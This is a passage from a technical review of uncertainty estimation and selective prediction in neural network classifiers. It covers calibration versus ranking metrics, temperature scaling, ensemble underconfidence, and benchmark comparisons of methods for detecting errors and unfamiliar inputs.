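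Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, use a geometric score that needs only one pass. They treat the correct answer as an arrow with a length and a direction, and train the network to predict both separately. The direction should itself be an arrow of length 1, but the network can miss this target. The uncertainty score is:

u = predicted length × |length of the predicted direction − 1|

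In classification, the correct answer is a vector with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class, so its length is 1. If an image could equally well belong to either of two classes, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5 for each. This prediction has a length of 0.71, so with a predicted length of 1, u is 0.29. The prediction must also be at least 0.29 away from the correct answer, because their lengths differ by that much. A high u therefore also implies a large error, provided the network predicts the length accurately.

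The score can reveal some errors with near certainty, but a low score doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct. An arrow of length 1 can point in completely the wrong direction, so an incorrect prediction can have a score of zero.

In its basic form, the method was worse than softmax certainty at telling CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. Training on blends of images from different classes made it slightly better than softmax. Choi and colleagues report stronger results on two regression tasks: estimating distances in photographs of rooms, with added noise, and predicting the shape of holes in semiconductor wafers. The table shows the rank correlation between uncertainty and actual error, and how often the true value lay within two standard deviations of the prediction, which should be about 95% of the time.

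| Method | Distance: correlation | Distance: within two deviations | Wafers: correlation | Wafers: within two deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping | 0.54 | 88.0% | 0.76 | 86.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.47 | 92.8% | 0.12 | 87.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.26 | 90.3% | −0.06 | 89.6% |
| Evidential learning | 0.14 | 92.5% | −0.18 | 88.1% |

The geometric score best identified the predictions with large errors, especially on the wafers. But its ranges contained the true value least often on both tasks, even after Choi and colleagues rescaled every method's uncertainty on separate data. On the distance task, its typical prediction error was also 20 to 25% higher than the other methods'. Choi and colleagues explain that small errors in the predicted length and direction can add up when the network combines them.

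## Caution, calibration and ranking as separate properties

Learned confidence on CIFAR-10 and Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping on the wafers both gave poorly calibrated certainty values that were still useful for finding errors. This is possible because a method's certainty values can have any one of caution, calibration and ranking quality without the others.

### Definitions

Caution is the tendency to give low certainty values to correct and false predictions alike. One simple measure is the share of predictions whose certainty falls below a fixed threshold. Low values can be appropriate, since a network that is correct 30% of the time should have an average certainty of 0.3.

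Calibration compares the values with hit rates. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every certainty value t:

P(the prediction is correct, given that g(x) = t) = t

Among predictions given confidence t, the confidence values are overconfident if the fraction of correct predictions is below t and underconfident if it is above t. Underconfidence therefore depends on accuracy, while caution does not. A deep ensemble can be more cautious than a single network and still be overconfident.

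Ranking quality depends only on the order of the confidence values. If every false prediction has a lower value than every correct one, a single threshold separates them completely. Ambiguous images usually make this impossible, so the best a method can aim for is to order predictions by their probability of being correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) proves a general version of this, that the expected area under a curve of loss against rejection is smallest when the inputs are ordered by expected loss.

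Calibration requires only that, among all predictions with the same certainty value, the fraction that are correct equals that value. Calibrated values can therefore have no useful order. If each value instead equalled the probability that its particular prediction is correct, the values would be both calibrated and in the best possible order.

### Four sets of values for the same predictions

An invented example shows how independent these properties can be. A classifier makes 1,000 predictions, of which 900 are correct. One method gives a certainty of 0.95 to 700 predictions (665 correct), 0.85 to 200 (170 correct) and 0.65 to 100 (65 correct). The table compares these graded values with three alternatives for the same predictions. The next two parts explain the measures in its last three columns.

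| Certainty values | Coverage at threshold 0.5 | RER at threshold 0.5 | Calibration error | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded: 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 | 100% | 10% | 0 | 0.056 | 0.72 |
| Squared: 0.90, 0.72, 0.42 | 90% | 6.5% | 0.08 | 0.056 | 0.72 |
| Constant: 0.9 for all | 100% | 10% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| Tiny: 0.02 if correct, 0.01 if false | 0% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.005 | 1 |

A model that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated if 90% of its predictions are correct. That confidence is useless for rejection, because any threshold accepts either every prediction or none. Wu and Gales describe a related case, a model that ignores its input and always outputs how common each class is. That model is also perfectly calibrated, however inaccurate its predictions are.

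The tiny values have the opposite combination of perfect ranking and poor calibration. A system with a threshold of 0.015 would accept all 900 correct predictions and reject all 100 false ones. But anyone who read 0.02 as a 2% chance of being correct would be badly misled, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would never act.

As in the earlier example with three predictions, squaring the values preserves their ranking, but they are no longer calibrated. At a threshold of 0.5, the system rejects 35 false and 65 correct predictions, as it would at a threshold of 0.71 on the original values.

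### Measures of calibration

A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by certainty and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average certainty. Calibrated values lie on the diagonal, underconfident ones above it and overconfident ones below. Rahaman and Thiery instead plot the difference between accuracy and certainty, so a calibrated model's curve is a flat line at zero.

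The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With N predictions in M bins and n_m predictions in bin m, it is:

ECE = (n_1/N) × |accuracy_1 − certainty_1| + … + (n_M/N) × |accuracy_M − certainty_M|

For the squared values, this gives 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.23, or about 0.08. Many papers multiply the result by 100 and report it in percentage points.

A single calibration error value omits several things that matter for rejection, including the direction of the error. A value of 0.08 could come from overconfidence or underconfidence, but only overconfidence leads a system to trust predictions more than it should. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a reliability diagram covers the whole range of certainty values, so it shows the direction.

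Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 100 predictions have a certainty of 0.81 and are all correct, while another 100 have a certainty of 0.89 and only 70 are correct. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average certainty and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though the less accurate predictions have the higher certainty. Narrower bins would reveal the problem, but each would contain fewer predictions, making its accuracy noisier. Wu and Gales point out that the choice of bins changes the result, so a calibration error means little unless the bins are also reported.

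### Measures of ranking quality

The risk–coverage curve starts with the prediction that has the highest certainty value, adds the others in descending order and plots selective risk at each step. The area under this curve, the AURC, is the average of these risks. If R_k is the share of false predictions among the k most certain ones, then:

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N

A lower AURC is better. Tied values need a rule because their order is arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on rejection in image classification, uses the expected risk under a random order within each group of ties. The table above follows the same rule, so the constant value of 0.9 has a risk of 10% at every coverage and an AURC of 0.100.

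A classifier that makes fewer errors has a lower AURC even if its ranking is no better. The excess AURC (E-AURC) reduces this problem by subtracting the AURC of a perfect order for the same classifier. If the classifier's accuracy is *a*, the highest possible accuracy among accepted predictions at coverage *c* is 1 when *c* ≤ *a* and *a*/*c* otherwise. With 90% accuracy and 95% coverage, for example, even a perfect order leaves 5.3% of the accepted predictions wrong. The perfect order in the table has an AURC of 0.005, so the graded values have an E-AURC of 0.051.

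The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher certainty value than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that certainty completely separates correct predictions from false ones.

A strictly increasing change of scale preserves the order of uncertainty values and creates no new ties, so it does not affect the risk–coverage curve, the AURC, the E-AURC or the AUROC. These measures therefore cannot detect badly scaled values. The same change can alter the reliability diagram, the ECE and the rejection rates at a fixed threshold. *ECUASₙ* (2026), which proposes metrics for systems that report uncertainty, found that AURC hardly changed when calibration greatly reduced the ECE. It concludes that AURC is inadequate for judging certainty values that people will read as probabilities.

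AURC also treats all errors alike. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with the same sequence of correct and false predictions have the same AURC, however serious each error is. One car might mistake a pedestrian for a static object with high certainty and a traffic cone for a bollard with low certainty, while another does the reverse. Their AURC would be the same, although the first car is far more dangerous at any threshold between the two certainties.

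A study that reports only one kind of measure can therefore miss problems that the other would reveal. According to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), calibration studies often report ECE without risk–coverage analysis, and rejection studies often report AURC without checking whether the confidence values are numerically accurate.

### The argument that caution is safer

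The white paper by Henne and colleagues holds that underconfidence benefits safety. The reasoning behind this view has four premises:

1. The most dangerous outcome is a false prediction that the system accepts.
2. The system rejects every prediction whose certainty value is below the threshold.
3. At the same threshold, a cautious method gives more false predictions a value below it.
4. An unnecessary rejection does less harm than an accepted error.

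A system is therefore safer with a more cautious method. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the application. It fails if the fallback is itself dangerous, as with sudden braking on a motorway. Where the premise holds, the argument is sound for two methods that use the same threshold.

Caution alone is no reason to prefer one method over another, because the two methods don't have to use the same threshold. If the more cautious method's confidence values are a strictly increasing function f of the other method's values g(x), then f(g(x)) is at least τ exactly when g(x) is at least f⁻¹(τ). A designer can therefore reproduce every decision of the cautious method by raising the threshold on the other one. If the cautious values are not such a function, the two methods rank the predictions differently, and risk–coverage curves show which ranking is better at each level of coverage.

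One defence of cautious methods is Henne and colleagues' point that a wide range of values allows finer control. Placing thresholds closer together usually achieves the same, but not when values become identical. In a ten-class network that uses 32-bit numbers, the softmax certainty rounds to exactly 1 once the top score is about 20 ahead of all the others, so no threshold can separate a prediction with a lead of 20 from one with a lead of 40. Rabanser and Papernot list such ties as a source of lost performance and recommend higher numerical precision. A designer could also apply the threshold to the lead in the raw scores, which doesn't saturate. Henne and colleagues' point therefore holds for rounded softmax values, but neither remedy requires a cautious method.

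The stronger reply is that people often fix thresholds before they see any data from the system in use. A supplier might ship a network to customers who all reject predictions with confidence below 0.8. The customers can't tell how far to raise the threshold, because they don't know how confidence relates to errors.

When certainty values are calibrated, a fixed threshold limits selective risk. The risk equals 1 minus the average certainty of the accepted predictions, so at a threshold of τ it is at most 1 − τ. At a threshold of 0.95, no more than 5% of the accepted predictions should be false. This limit also holds when the values are underconfident throughout the range, since the hit rates are then higher than the values. When the values are overconfident, the risk can exceed the limit. If the 1,000 predictions in the example had values of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.90 instead of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.65,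 a threshold of 0.95 would accept 900 of them, and 7.2% of those would be false.

Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence when nobody can adjust the threshold. But it reduces coverage, since calibrated values would stay within the same limit while rejecting fewer correct predictions. The safety advantage disappears if the values stop being underconfident in use. Rahaman and Thiery measured how far each CIFAR-10 test image was from the training images and found that overconfidence grew with this distance. A method that is underconfident in the laboratory may therefore no longer be so on unfamiliar inputs, where caution would be most useful.

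A small set of labelled examples from the system's actual use is often enough to avoid the problem. If a designer sets the threshold on m examples to reach a coverage of c, Rabanser and Papernot put the typical deviation from c in use at about √(c(1 − c)/m), or roughly one percentage point for a coverage of 90% and 1,000 examples. The designer can also aim for a particular risk instead. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tests this by setting thresholds for a range of target risks and averaging the gap between each target and the risk on test data. A designer with a risk limit needs to know this target calibration error, which can be computed even if the certainty values aren't probabilities.

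### Temperature scaling

The usual way to repair badly calibrated values is temperature scaling. The constant that divides the raw scores is the temperature, T:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

Temperatures above 1 spread the probability more evenly, and temperatures below 1 concentrate it. In the pedestrian example, T = 2 lowers the softmax certainty from 0.66 to 0.50. The developer chooses the T with the lowest cross-entropy loss on separate labelled data, without changing the network's weights. Most classifiers are overconfident, so the fitted temperature is typically above 1, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes temperature scaling as the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective.

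Changing the softmax temperature T doesn't change the predicted class or the accuracy, and the order of certainty values across images changes little. With two classes, the order doesn't change at all. If the top class's logit exceeds the other by d, its certainty is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), which rises with d at every temperature, so the image with the larger d always has the higher certainty.

With three or more classes, some pairs of images can change places. Rabanser and Papernot give this example:

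| | Lead over the other two classes | Certainty at T = 1 | Certainty at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Image B | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At T = 1, a system would reject image B before image A, and at T = 3 it would reject A before B. At low temperatures, the order depends mainly on the top logit's lead over the runner-up, which is larger for image A. At high temperatures, it depends on the top logit's average lead over all other classes, which is larger for image B.

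Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps affect only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, because two images have equal certainty only at isolated temperatures. This probably understates how often swaps occur, since changing T from 1 to 3 swaps every pair whose certainty values cross anywhere between those temperatures. In their main text, they are more careful and report small measured improvements in rejection from temperature scaling. Still, the practical effect seems minor. In the ImageNet test by Wieczorek and colleagues, temperature scaling removed more than half of the calibration error and left AURC almost unchanged.

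Other calibration methods can make rejection worse. Histogram binning replaces every value in a bin with the same number, so predictions within a bin can no longer be ranked by how safe they are. Rabanser and Papernot first list it among the methods that preserve the order, but they later warn against using it for rejection because it destroys the order within each bin. The warning is right because a function that maps different values to the same number is not strictly increasing.

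### Underconfidence in ensembles of calibrated networks

Calibration can also get worse when ranking improves. Suppose two networks classify images into two equally common classes. Each is correct 80% of the time, makes its errors independently of the other and always gives its prediction a certainty of 0.8. Both networks are perfectly calibrated, but neither can rank its predictions.

The networks agree on 68% of the images, and 94% of those predictions are correct. Averaging two confidence values of 0.8 still gives 0.8, so the ensemble is underconfident whenever its members agree. On the remaining 32%, the average is 0.5 for each class, which is also the chance of being right. The ensemble separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones, which neither network could do alone, but its confidence values are no longer calibrated.

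Rahaman and Thiery's proof for two classes covers the general case. For a network that gives the first class a probability of p, let y be 1 if this class is correct and 0 otherwise. They define a deviation score:

D = average of (y − p)² − average of p(1 − p)

The first average is the squared error the network really makes, and the other is the error its probabilities imply. D is zero for calibrated values and negative for underconfident ones. For an ensemble of equally weighted networks, they show that:

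D of the ensemble = average D of its members − average of (p_i − p_j)² over all pairs of members

(The pairs include each network with itself.) If all members are calibrated, the ensemble's D is negative unless their predictions are identical. In the example with two networks, D is −0.058. The disagreement that makes an ensemble useful for rejection therefore also makes it underconfident.

Wu and Gales reach a similar conclusion for any number of classes. They use their rule that an ensemble is never more certain than its average member. If the members are calibrated, their average certainty equals their average accuracy. If the ensemble is more accurate than its members, its average certainty must therefore be lower than its accuracy.

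The effect is large in practice. Rahaman and Thiery measured it on CIFAR-100 with the full training set:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual networks | 70.8% | 9.8 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9 |
| Individual networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2 |
| Average first, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4 |

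The unscaled networks were overconfident, so averaging brought their certainty closer to their accuracy. Early research on deep ensembles usually averaged such networks, and Rahaman and Thiery think this explains the common belief that ensembles are naturally calibrated. When they calibrated the networks first, averaging made the calibration error six times as large.

Their remedy, which they call pool-then-calibrate, is to average the members' probabilities first and then fit one temperature T to the result. Each averaged probability is raised to the power 1/T and divided by the sum of the results. The best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments because the averaged confidences were too low. In the example with two networks, T = 0.5 turns 0.8 into 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the ensemble becomes perfectly calibrated. Fitting a shared temperature to the members worked about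 as well, provided they chose it to calibrate the average and not the individual networks.

Fitting a temperature takes little data. In an experiment with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, using 50 of them to fit the temperature cut the calibration error of large ensembles from about 14 points to about 3. These networks were trained with mixup, which blends images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident even before averaging. With mixup and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100, calibration error was 4.9 points for individual models and 9.1 for their average.

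Rahaman and Thiery also claim that pool-then-calibrate is better at detecting unfamiliar images. They trained on CIFAR-10, tested on visually different classes from CIFAR-100 and compared the median entropy of familiar and unfamiliar images. The difference was 0.36 for the plain ensemble and 0.52 after calibration. But a difference between medians depends on scale, and a temperature below 1 can widen it without changing which images have the higher entropy. The result is therefore weak evidence of better detection. An AUROC would have shown whether detection improved, because it depends only on how the images are ranked.

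### What changes the order of predictions

Rabanser and Papernot studied directly whether calibration helps with rejection, after earlier research had reached conflicting conclusions. They call the difference between the accuracy of a perfect order and a system's actual accuracy at the same coverage the selective-classification gap. Averaged over all levels of coverage, this gap is the E-AURC. They show that five sources together limit its size:

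- noise in the data, which makes some labels unpredictable
- a network too simple to learn the task
- a poor order of certainty values
- chance variation in a limited test set
- imperfect training and distribution shift.

Only a change in the order can reduce the ranking term, so a strictly increasing rescaling doesn't change it. The result is an upper bound, and one improvement can reduce several terms at once. For example, a larger network often makes fewer errors and also ranks them better. A designer can therefore use the five terms as a checklist, but not as exact shares of the gap.

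The main experiment used three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-100 to compare softmax certainty, temperature scaling, a deep ensemble of five networks and self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of uncertain examples during training. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training reduced both slightly, and the ensemble reduced the gap most. The paper reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, on photographs of 196 car models and in a small test with a language model that answered multiple-choice questions. The gap also widened as noise, blur and similar corruptions of CIFAR-10 images grew stronger, so certainty scores that rank predictions well on familiar images may not do so in use.

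Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether the networks contained information about their errors that was missing from their certainty values. They trained a small extra network on the classifier's internal features to predict whether each prediction would be wrong, and compared its squared error with that of the certainty values. On CIFAR-10, the extra network did barely better than the certainty values. On CIFAR-100, it clearly beat softmax certainty, with and without temperature scaling, but had little advantage over the ensemble or self-adaptive training. On the car photographs, it had little advantage over the ensemble but a larger one over the other methods.

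They interpret this advantage as a measure of ranking error, but squared error also depends on scale. The extra network could beat overconfident softmax values just by predicting errors more often, without ranking the predictions any better. The result for temperature scaling is more convincing because temperature scaling had already corrected most of the scale. This result suggests that the softmax output discards some information about errors, and that methods using internal features or several networks can recover it.

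One finding seems to contradict the separation of calibration and ranking. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested the MedFuse model on 25 clinical conditions and rejected its least confident predictions. Rejecting more predictions should have improved the results, but for many conditions it did not. Where calibration was worse for patients who had the condition, results under rejection were also worse, and the paper concludes that calibration drives selective performance.

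A correlation across conditions can't establish this, because a rare or difficult condition may cause both problems. But calibration can improve rejection when the error in the certainty values differs between identifiable groups. Suppose positive predictions have a certainty of 0.6 and are correct 90% of the time, while negative predictions have a certainty of 0.8 and are correct 80% of the time. A threshold of 0.7 rejects the more reliable group. Calibrating the two groups separately would give them values of 0.9 and 0.8, reversing their order. Applying one strictly increasing function to all predictions could not change the order. A designer can check for such differences by drawing a separate reliability diagram for each predicted class.

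## Which methods separate errors from correct answers

The risk–coverage curve and the AUROC depend only on the order of the certainty values, so they allow cautious and confident methods to be compared without choosing a threshold. Deep ensembles are usually among the best methods in these comparisons. A single ordinary network comes close to them on familiar images, and evidential networks tend to do worse than either. On unfamiliar images, the ensembles' lead is often larger, but no method detects such images reliably.

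### Familiar images in the probly benchmark

Hofman and colleagues used their software package to compare 23 uncertainty methods with a single ordinary network on ImageNet. They ran each method three times on ResNet-50, and also tested all of them, plus three others, on CIFAR-10 with the smaller ResNet-18. For each method, they rejected a growing share of the most uncertain predictions and measured the accuracy of the rest. The area under the resulting accuracy–rejection curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, which equals 1 minus the AURC.

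| Method | Networks or passes | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 93.5% | 99.7% |
| Bayesian neural network | 100 | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 | 92.1% | 99.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 91.4% | 99.4% |
| Evidential deep learning | 1 | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Posterior Network | 1 | 87.9% | 98.9% |

(The Bayesian neural network learns a mean and a variance for each weight and draws 100 sets of weights. Posterior Network is an evidential method that derives its evidence from the density of the training data.)

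Only six of the 23 methods beat the single network on ImageNet. The best was the deep ensemble, which made about 8 fewer errors per 1,000 accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage. This reduced the average selective risk by about a tenth. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble made only about 4 fewer errors per 1,000, but this cut the average selective risk by more than half, from about 0.7% to 0.3%.

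The training procedure may explain part of this difference. The ensemble's ten networks started from different random weights on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. Such networks are likely to share more errors, so the ImageNet result may understate what ten independently trained networks could achieve. Even this shortened training took about 25 hours for an ensemble and 3 hours for a single network.

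Monte Carlo dropout did worse than the single network on both datasets, even with 100 passes. This may be because ResNets normally have no dropout, and switching off half of the units made the predictions less accurate. The benchmark's tables don't include accuracy without rejection, so we can't tell from them whether a method made more errors or ranked them less well. The ensemble's lead may likewise come from making fewer errors rather than ranking them better, since averaging several networks also tends to prevent errors.

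Both evidential methods in the table did worse than the single network. Low certainty values alone can't explain this, because the AURC depends only on how the values rank predictions, not on their size. But these results come from one version of evidential deep learning, which produced the evidence with an exponential function and, on ImageNet, used a final penalty weight of only 0.01. The version that Sensoy and colleagues proposed, with ReLU and a full penalty, might rank predictions differently.

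### How the choice of score changes the result

Hofman and colleagues repeated the test with different scores for the methods that average several predictions. The networks and images stayed the same, so any change in the AURC comes from the score. The next table compares two scores on ImageNet, the entropy of the averaged probabilities and the largest averaged probability. A lower AURC is better.

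| Method | AURC with entropy | AURC with largest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 6.55 | 6.76 |
| Bayesian neural network | 7.02 | 8.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.95 | 8.50 |
| DropConnect | 8.08 | 8.54 |
| Laplace approximation | 8.43 | 7.77 |
| BatchEnsemble | 8.79 | 8.87 |
| Subensemble | 9.80 | 7.52 |
| SNGP | 10.80 | 10.39 |

DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of whole units. A subensemble, which trains ten output layers on top of one shared network, ranks seventh when scored by entropy but second when scored by the largest probability. The deep ensemble ranks first with both scores.

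Hofman and colleagues conclude that the scores are nearly interchangeable for rejecting predictions. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, but their ImageNet results do so only for some methods. For the subensemble, changing the score made almost three times as much difference as replacing the single network with a deep ensemble.

Surprisingly, average accuracy on ImageNet fell from 92.7% to 91.4% with temperature scaling, which doesn't change any predicted class and barely affected the AURC in the test by Wieczorek and colleagues. The score may again be responsible, because with 1,000 classes, entropy depends partly on how the remaining probability spreads over hundreds of unlikely classes, and the temperature changes that spread. A gap of one percentage point between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless both use the same score.

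### Ensembles that share most of their weights

A deep ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the memory of one. BatchEnsemble avoids most of this by giving all members the same weight matrix W in each layer. Member k has only three short lists of numbers of its own: r_k scales the layer's inputs, s_k scales its outputs and b_k shifts them. With g as the activation function, the member computes:

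output_k = g(s_k × W(r_k × input) + b_k)

Multiplication by r_k and s_k is elementwise. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W contains a million weights, and each member adds 3,000 numbers. Ten members therefore need 1.03 million numbers instead of about 10 million. A parallel processor can evaluate all the members together, but the method still averages ten outputs. It is therefore sampling-based and saves more memory than computation.

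In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a single network on five tabular datasets and two time series. They used ten members for both kinds of ensemble and repeated every experiment five times.

On the two tabular regression datasets, both kinds of ensemble ranked predictions by difficulty better than dropout or the single network. For forecasts of Melbourne's daily minimum temperature, the single network's ranking was so poor that its average error fell as less certain forecasts were included. The classification results were less clear. BatchEnsemble was the most accurate method at every level of coverage when predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. All four methods performed similarly on the other two classification datasets, which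 concerned breast cancer and vowel sounds.

Blørstad and colleagues also created a distribution shift. In each tabular dataset, they moved the examples with extreme values of the two most influential numerical features from the training data to the test data. The next table shows the results for California house prices, on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared errors are approximate because they come from rounded typical errors.

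| Method | Typical error, familiar data | Typical error, shifted data | Squared error, shifted | Predicted variance, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Single network | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

A correctly scaled predicted variance matches the average squared error. The sampling-based deep ensemble's variance was about 13 times too large and the single-pass network's was almost seven times too small, so by this comparison the ensemble was far more cautious.

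The single network still had the best calibration on this dataset when Blørstad and colleagues measured how often the true price fell inside the predicted range. Both results are possible if a few districts had enormous errors, because those districts would dominate the average squared error but each would count only once in the calibration measure. A designer worried about rare, large errors would therefore need more than this calibration measure.

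The networks in these tests had only two hidden layers of 32 units, so the results may not carry over to large image classifiers. Blørstad and colleagues acknowledge that another 2026 study, by Zamyatin and colleagues, found BatchEnsemble clearly worse than deep ensembles on images. The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues supports that finding, since BatchEnsemble scored 91.2% on ImageNet, which was below the single network, and only matched the single network on CIFAR-10.

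Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks make it hard for the members to become different, because these networks already reuse the same weights across an image. They concede that this doesn't explain why Zamyatin and colleagues saw a similar problem with an ordinary feed-forward network on MNIST. Another possible cause in the ImageNet test is that the members' scaling factors all started close to 1, which made the members nearly identical at first. BatchEnsemble is a reasonable substitute for a deep ensemble on small tabular problems, but the evidence for using it with cameras or medical scans is poor.

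### Unfamiliar images

A classifier can't be right about an image whose class is missing from its list, so a system should reject it. Hofman and colleagues tested this with two kinds of unfamiliar images, near and far. For networks trained on ImageNet, the near images showed objects similar to the training classes, and the far images showed textures or species of plants and animals. The AUROC here is the probability that an unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one.

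| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
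| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |

The deep ensemble clearly beat the single network on far images from ImageNet but was only slightly better on near ones. Temperature scaling, which uses one network and one fitted constant, achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain on the far images and did slightly better than the ensemble on the near ones. Temperature scaling was less effective on CIFAR-10.

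The credal wrapper used the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, with no further training. It records the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class, rather than averaging the probabilities. Its uncertainty score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within these limits. This improved the detection of unfamiliar images in all four tests, but didn't improve rejection on familiar images. On ImageNet, the wrapper scored 93.0% for rejection, compared with 93.5% for the averaged ensemble.

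Hofman and colleagues tested a measure of disagreement based on the largest probability, which is exactly zero whenever all members predict the same class. Because members agree on most inputs, familiar or not, this measure often fails to separate the two. With it, the deep ensemble's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.90 to 0.80, and SNGP's fell from 0.85 to 0.56, little better than guessing.

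### Distance and density in a single pass

Softmax compares the classes with one another, so it can give one class a high value even when the image resembles none of them. Distance-based methods instead measure how far the image's features (the numbers in one of the network's last layers) lie from those of the training images.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) gives each class a centre in the space of features. If an image's features lie at a distance d_k from the centre of class k, the class receives the value:

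exp(−d_k² / (2σ²))

The constant σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. The largest value is the certainty value. For two classes and σ = 1, the next table compares the certainty value with the result of dividing the values by their sum, as softmax would.

| Image | Distances to the two centres | Largest value | Largest value after division by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
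| Unfamiliar | 4 and 5 | 0.0003 | 0.99 |

Without the division, the unfamiliar image has a value close to zero. Dividing by the sum hides how far away the image is and makes it look slightly more certain than the familiar one.

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses density instead of distance. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. An image whose features have a low density under all of these distributions is probably unfamiliar. Posterior Network also estimates a density for each class. It multiplies this density by the number of training images in the class and uses the result as evidence for that class. The evidence is almost zero far from all the training data.

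These methods can work only if unfamiliar images have unusual features. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because a classifier can lower its loss by discarding every difference that doesn't help separate the training classes. A new kind of vehicle could then end up with the same features as a car. DDU and SNGP counter this with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. They combine it with connections that add a layer's input to its output, which helps preserve differences. Together these aim to keep the distance between the features of two images x and x′ within fixed multiples of the distance between the images, for some constants L and U:

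L × |x − x′| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ U × |x − x′|

On CIFAR-10, DDU detected near and far unfamiliar images about as well as a deep ensemble, with only one pass. On ImageNet, it beat the single network on far images but did much worse on near ones, with an AUROC of 0.681 against the single network's 0.777. This may be because, with 1,000 classes, a similar new class falls into a region that the training classes already occupy. Hofman and colleagues recommend DDU as an efficient alternative to ensembles. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, but DDU is a riskier choice where unfamiliar objects resemble familiar ones.

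Detecting unfamiliar images also differs from detecting errors. A blurred photograph of a cat can have typical features and still be hard to tell from a dog. For this reason, DDU uses density only to measure unfamiliarity and uses softmax entropy to measure ambiguity. Its score of 92.8% for rejection on ImageNet therefore comes from softmax and does not measure how well the density performs.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) found that single-pass methods detected unfamiliar inputs well but were poorly calibrated under distribution shift. The first finding looks too favourable in light of the 2026 benchmark, where SNGP was worse than the single network in all four tests and DUQ, which was tested only on CIFAR-10, was worse in both of its tests. The benchmark measures how well scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images,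 so it doesn't test whether certainty matches accuracy on degraded ones.

### VOLTA and the advantage of pretrained features

Ray and Srivastava (2026) propose a distance-based method in *VOLTA* that aims for good calibration. It starts with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights stay fixed. A small encoder turns the features into a vector of length 1, and each class has a learned prototype vector of the same length. The class scores measure how closely the image's vector points in the direction of each prototype. A softmax with a learned temperature converts these scores into probabilities, and ordinary temperature scaling on separate data then adjusts them.

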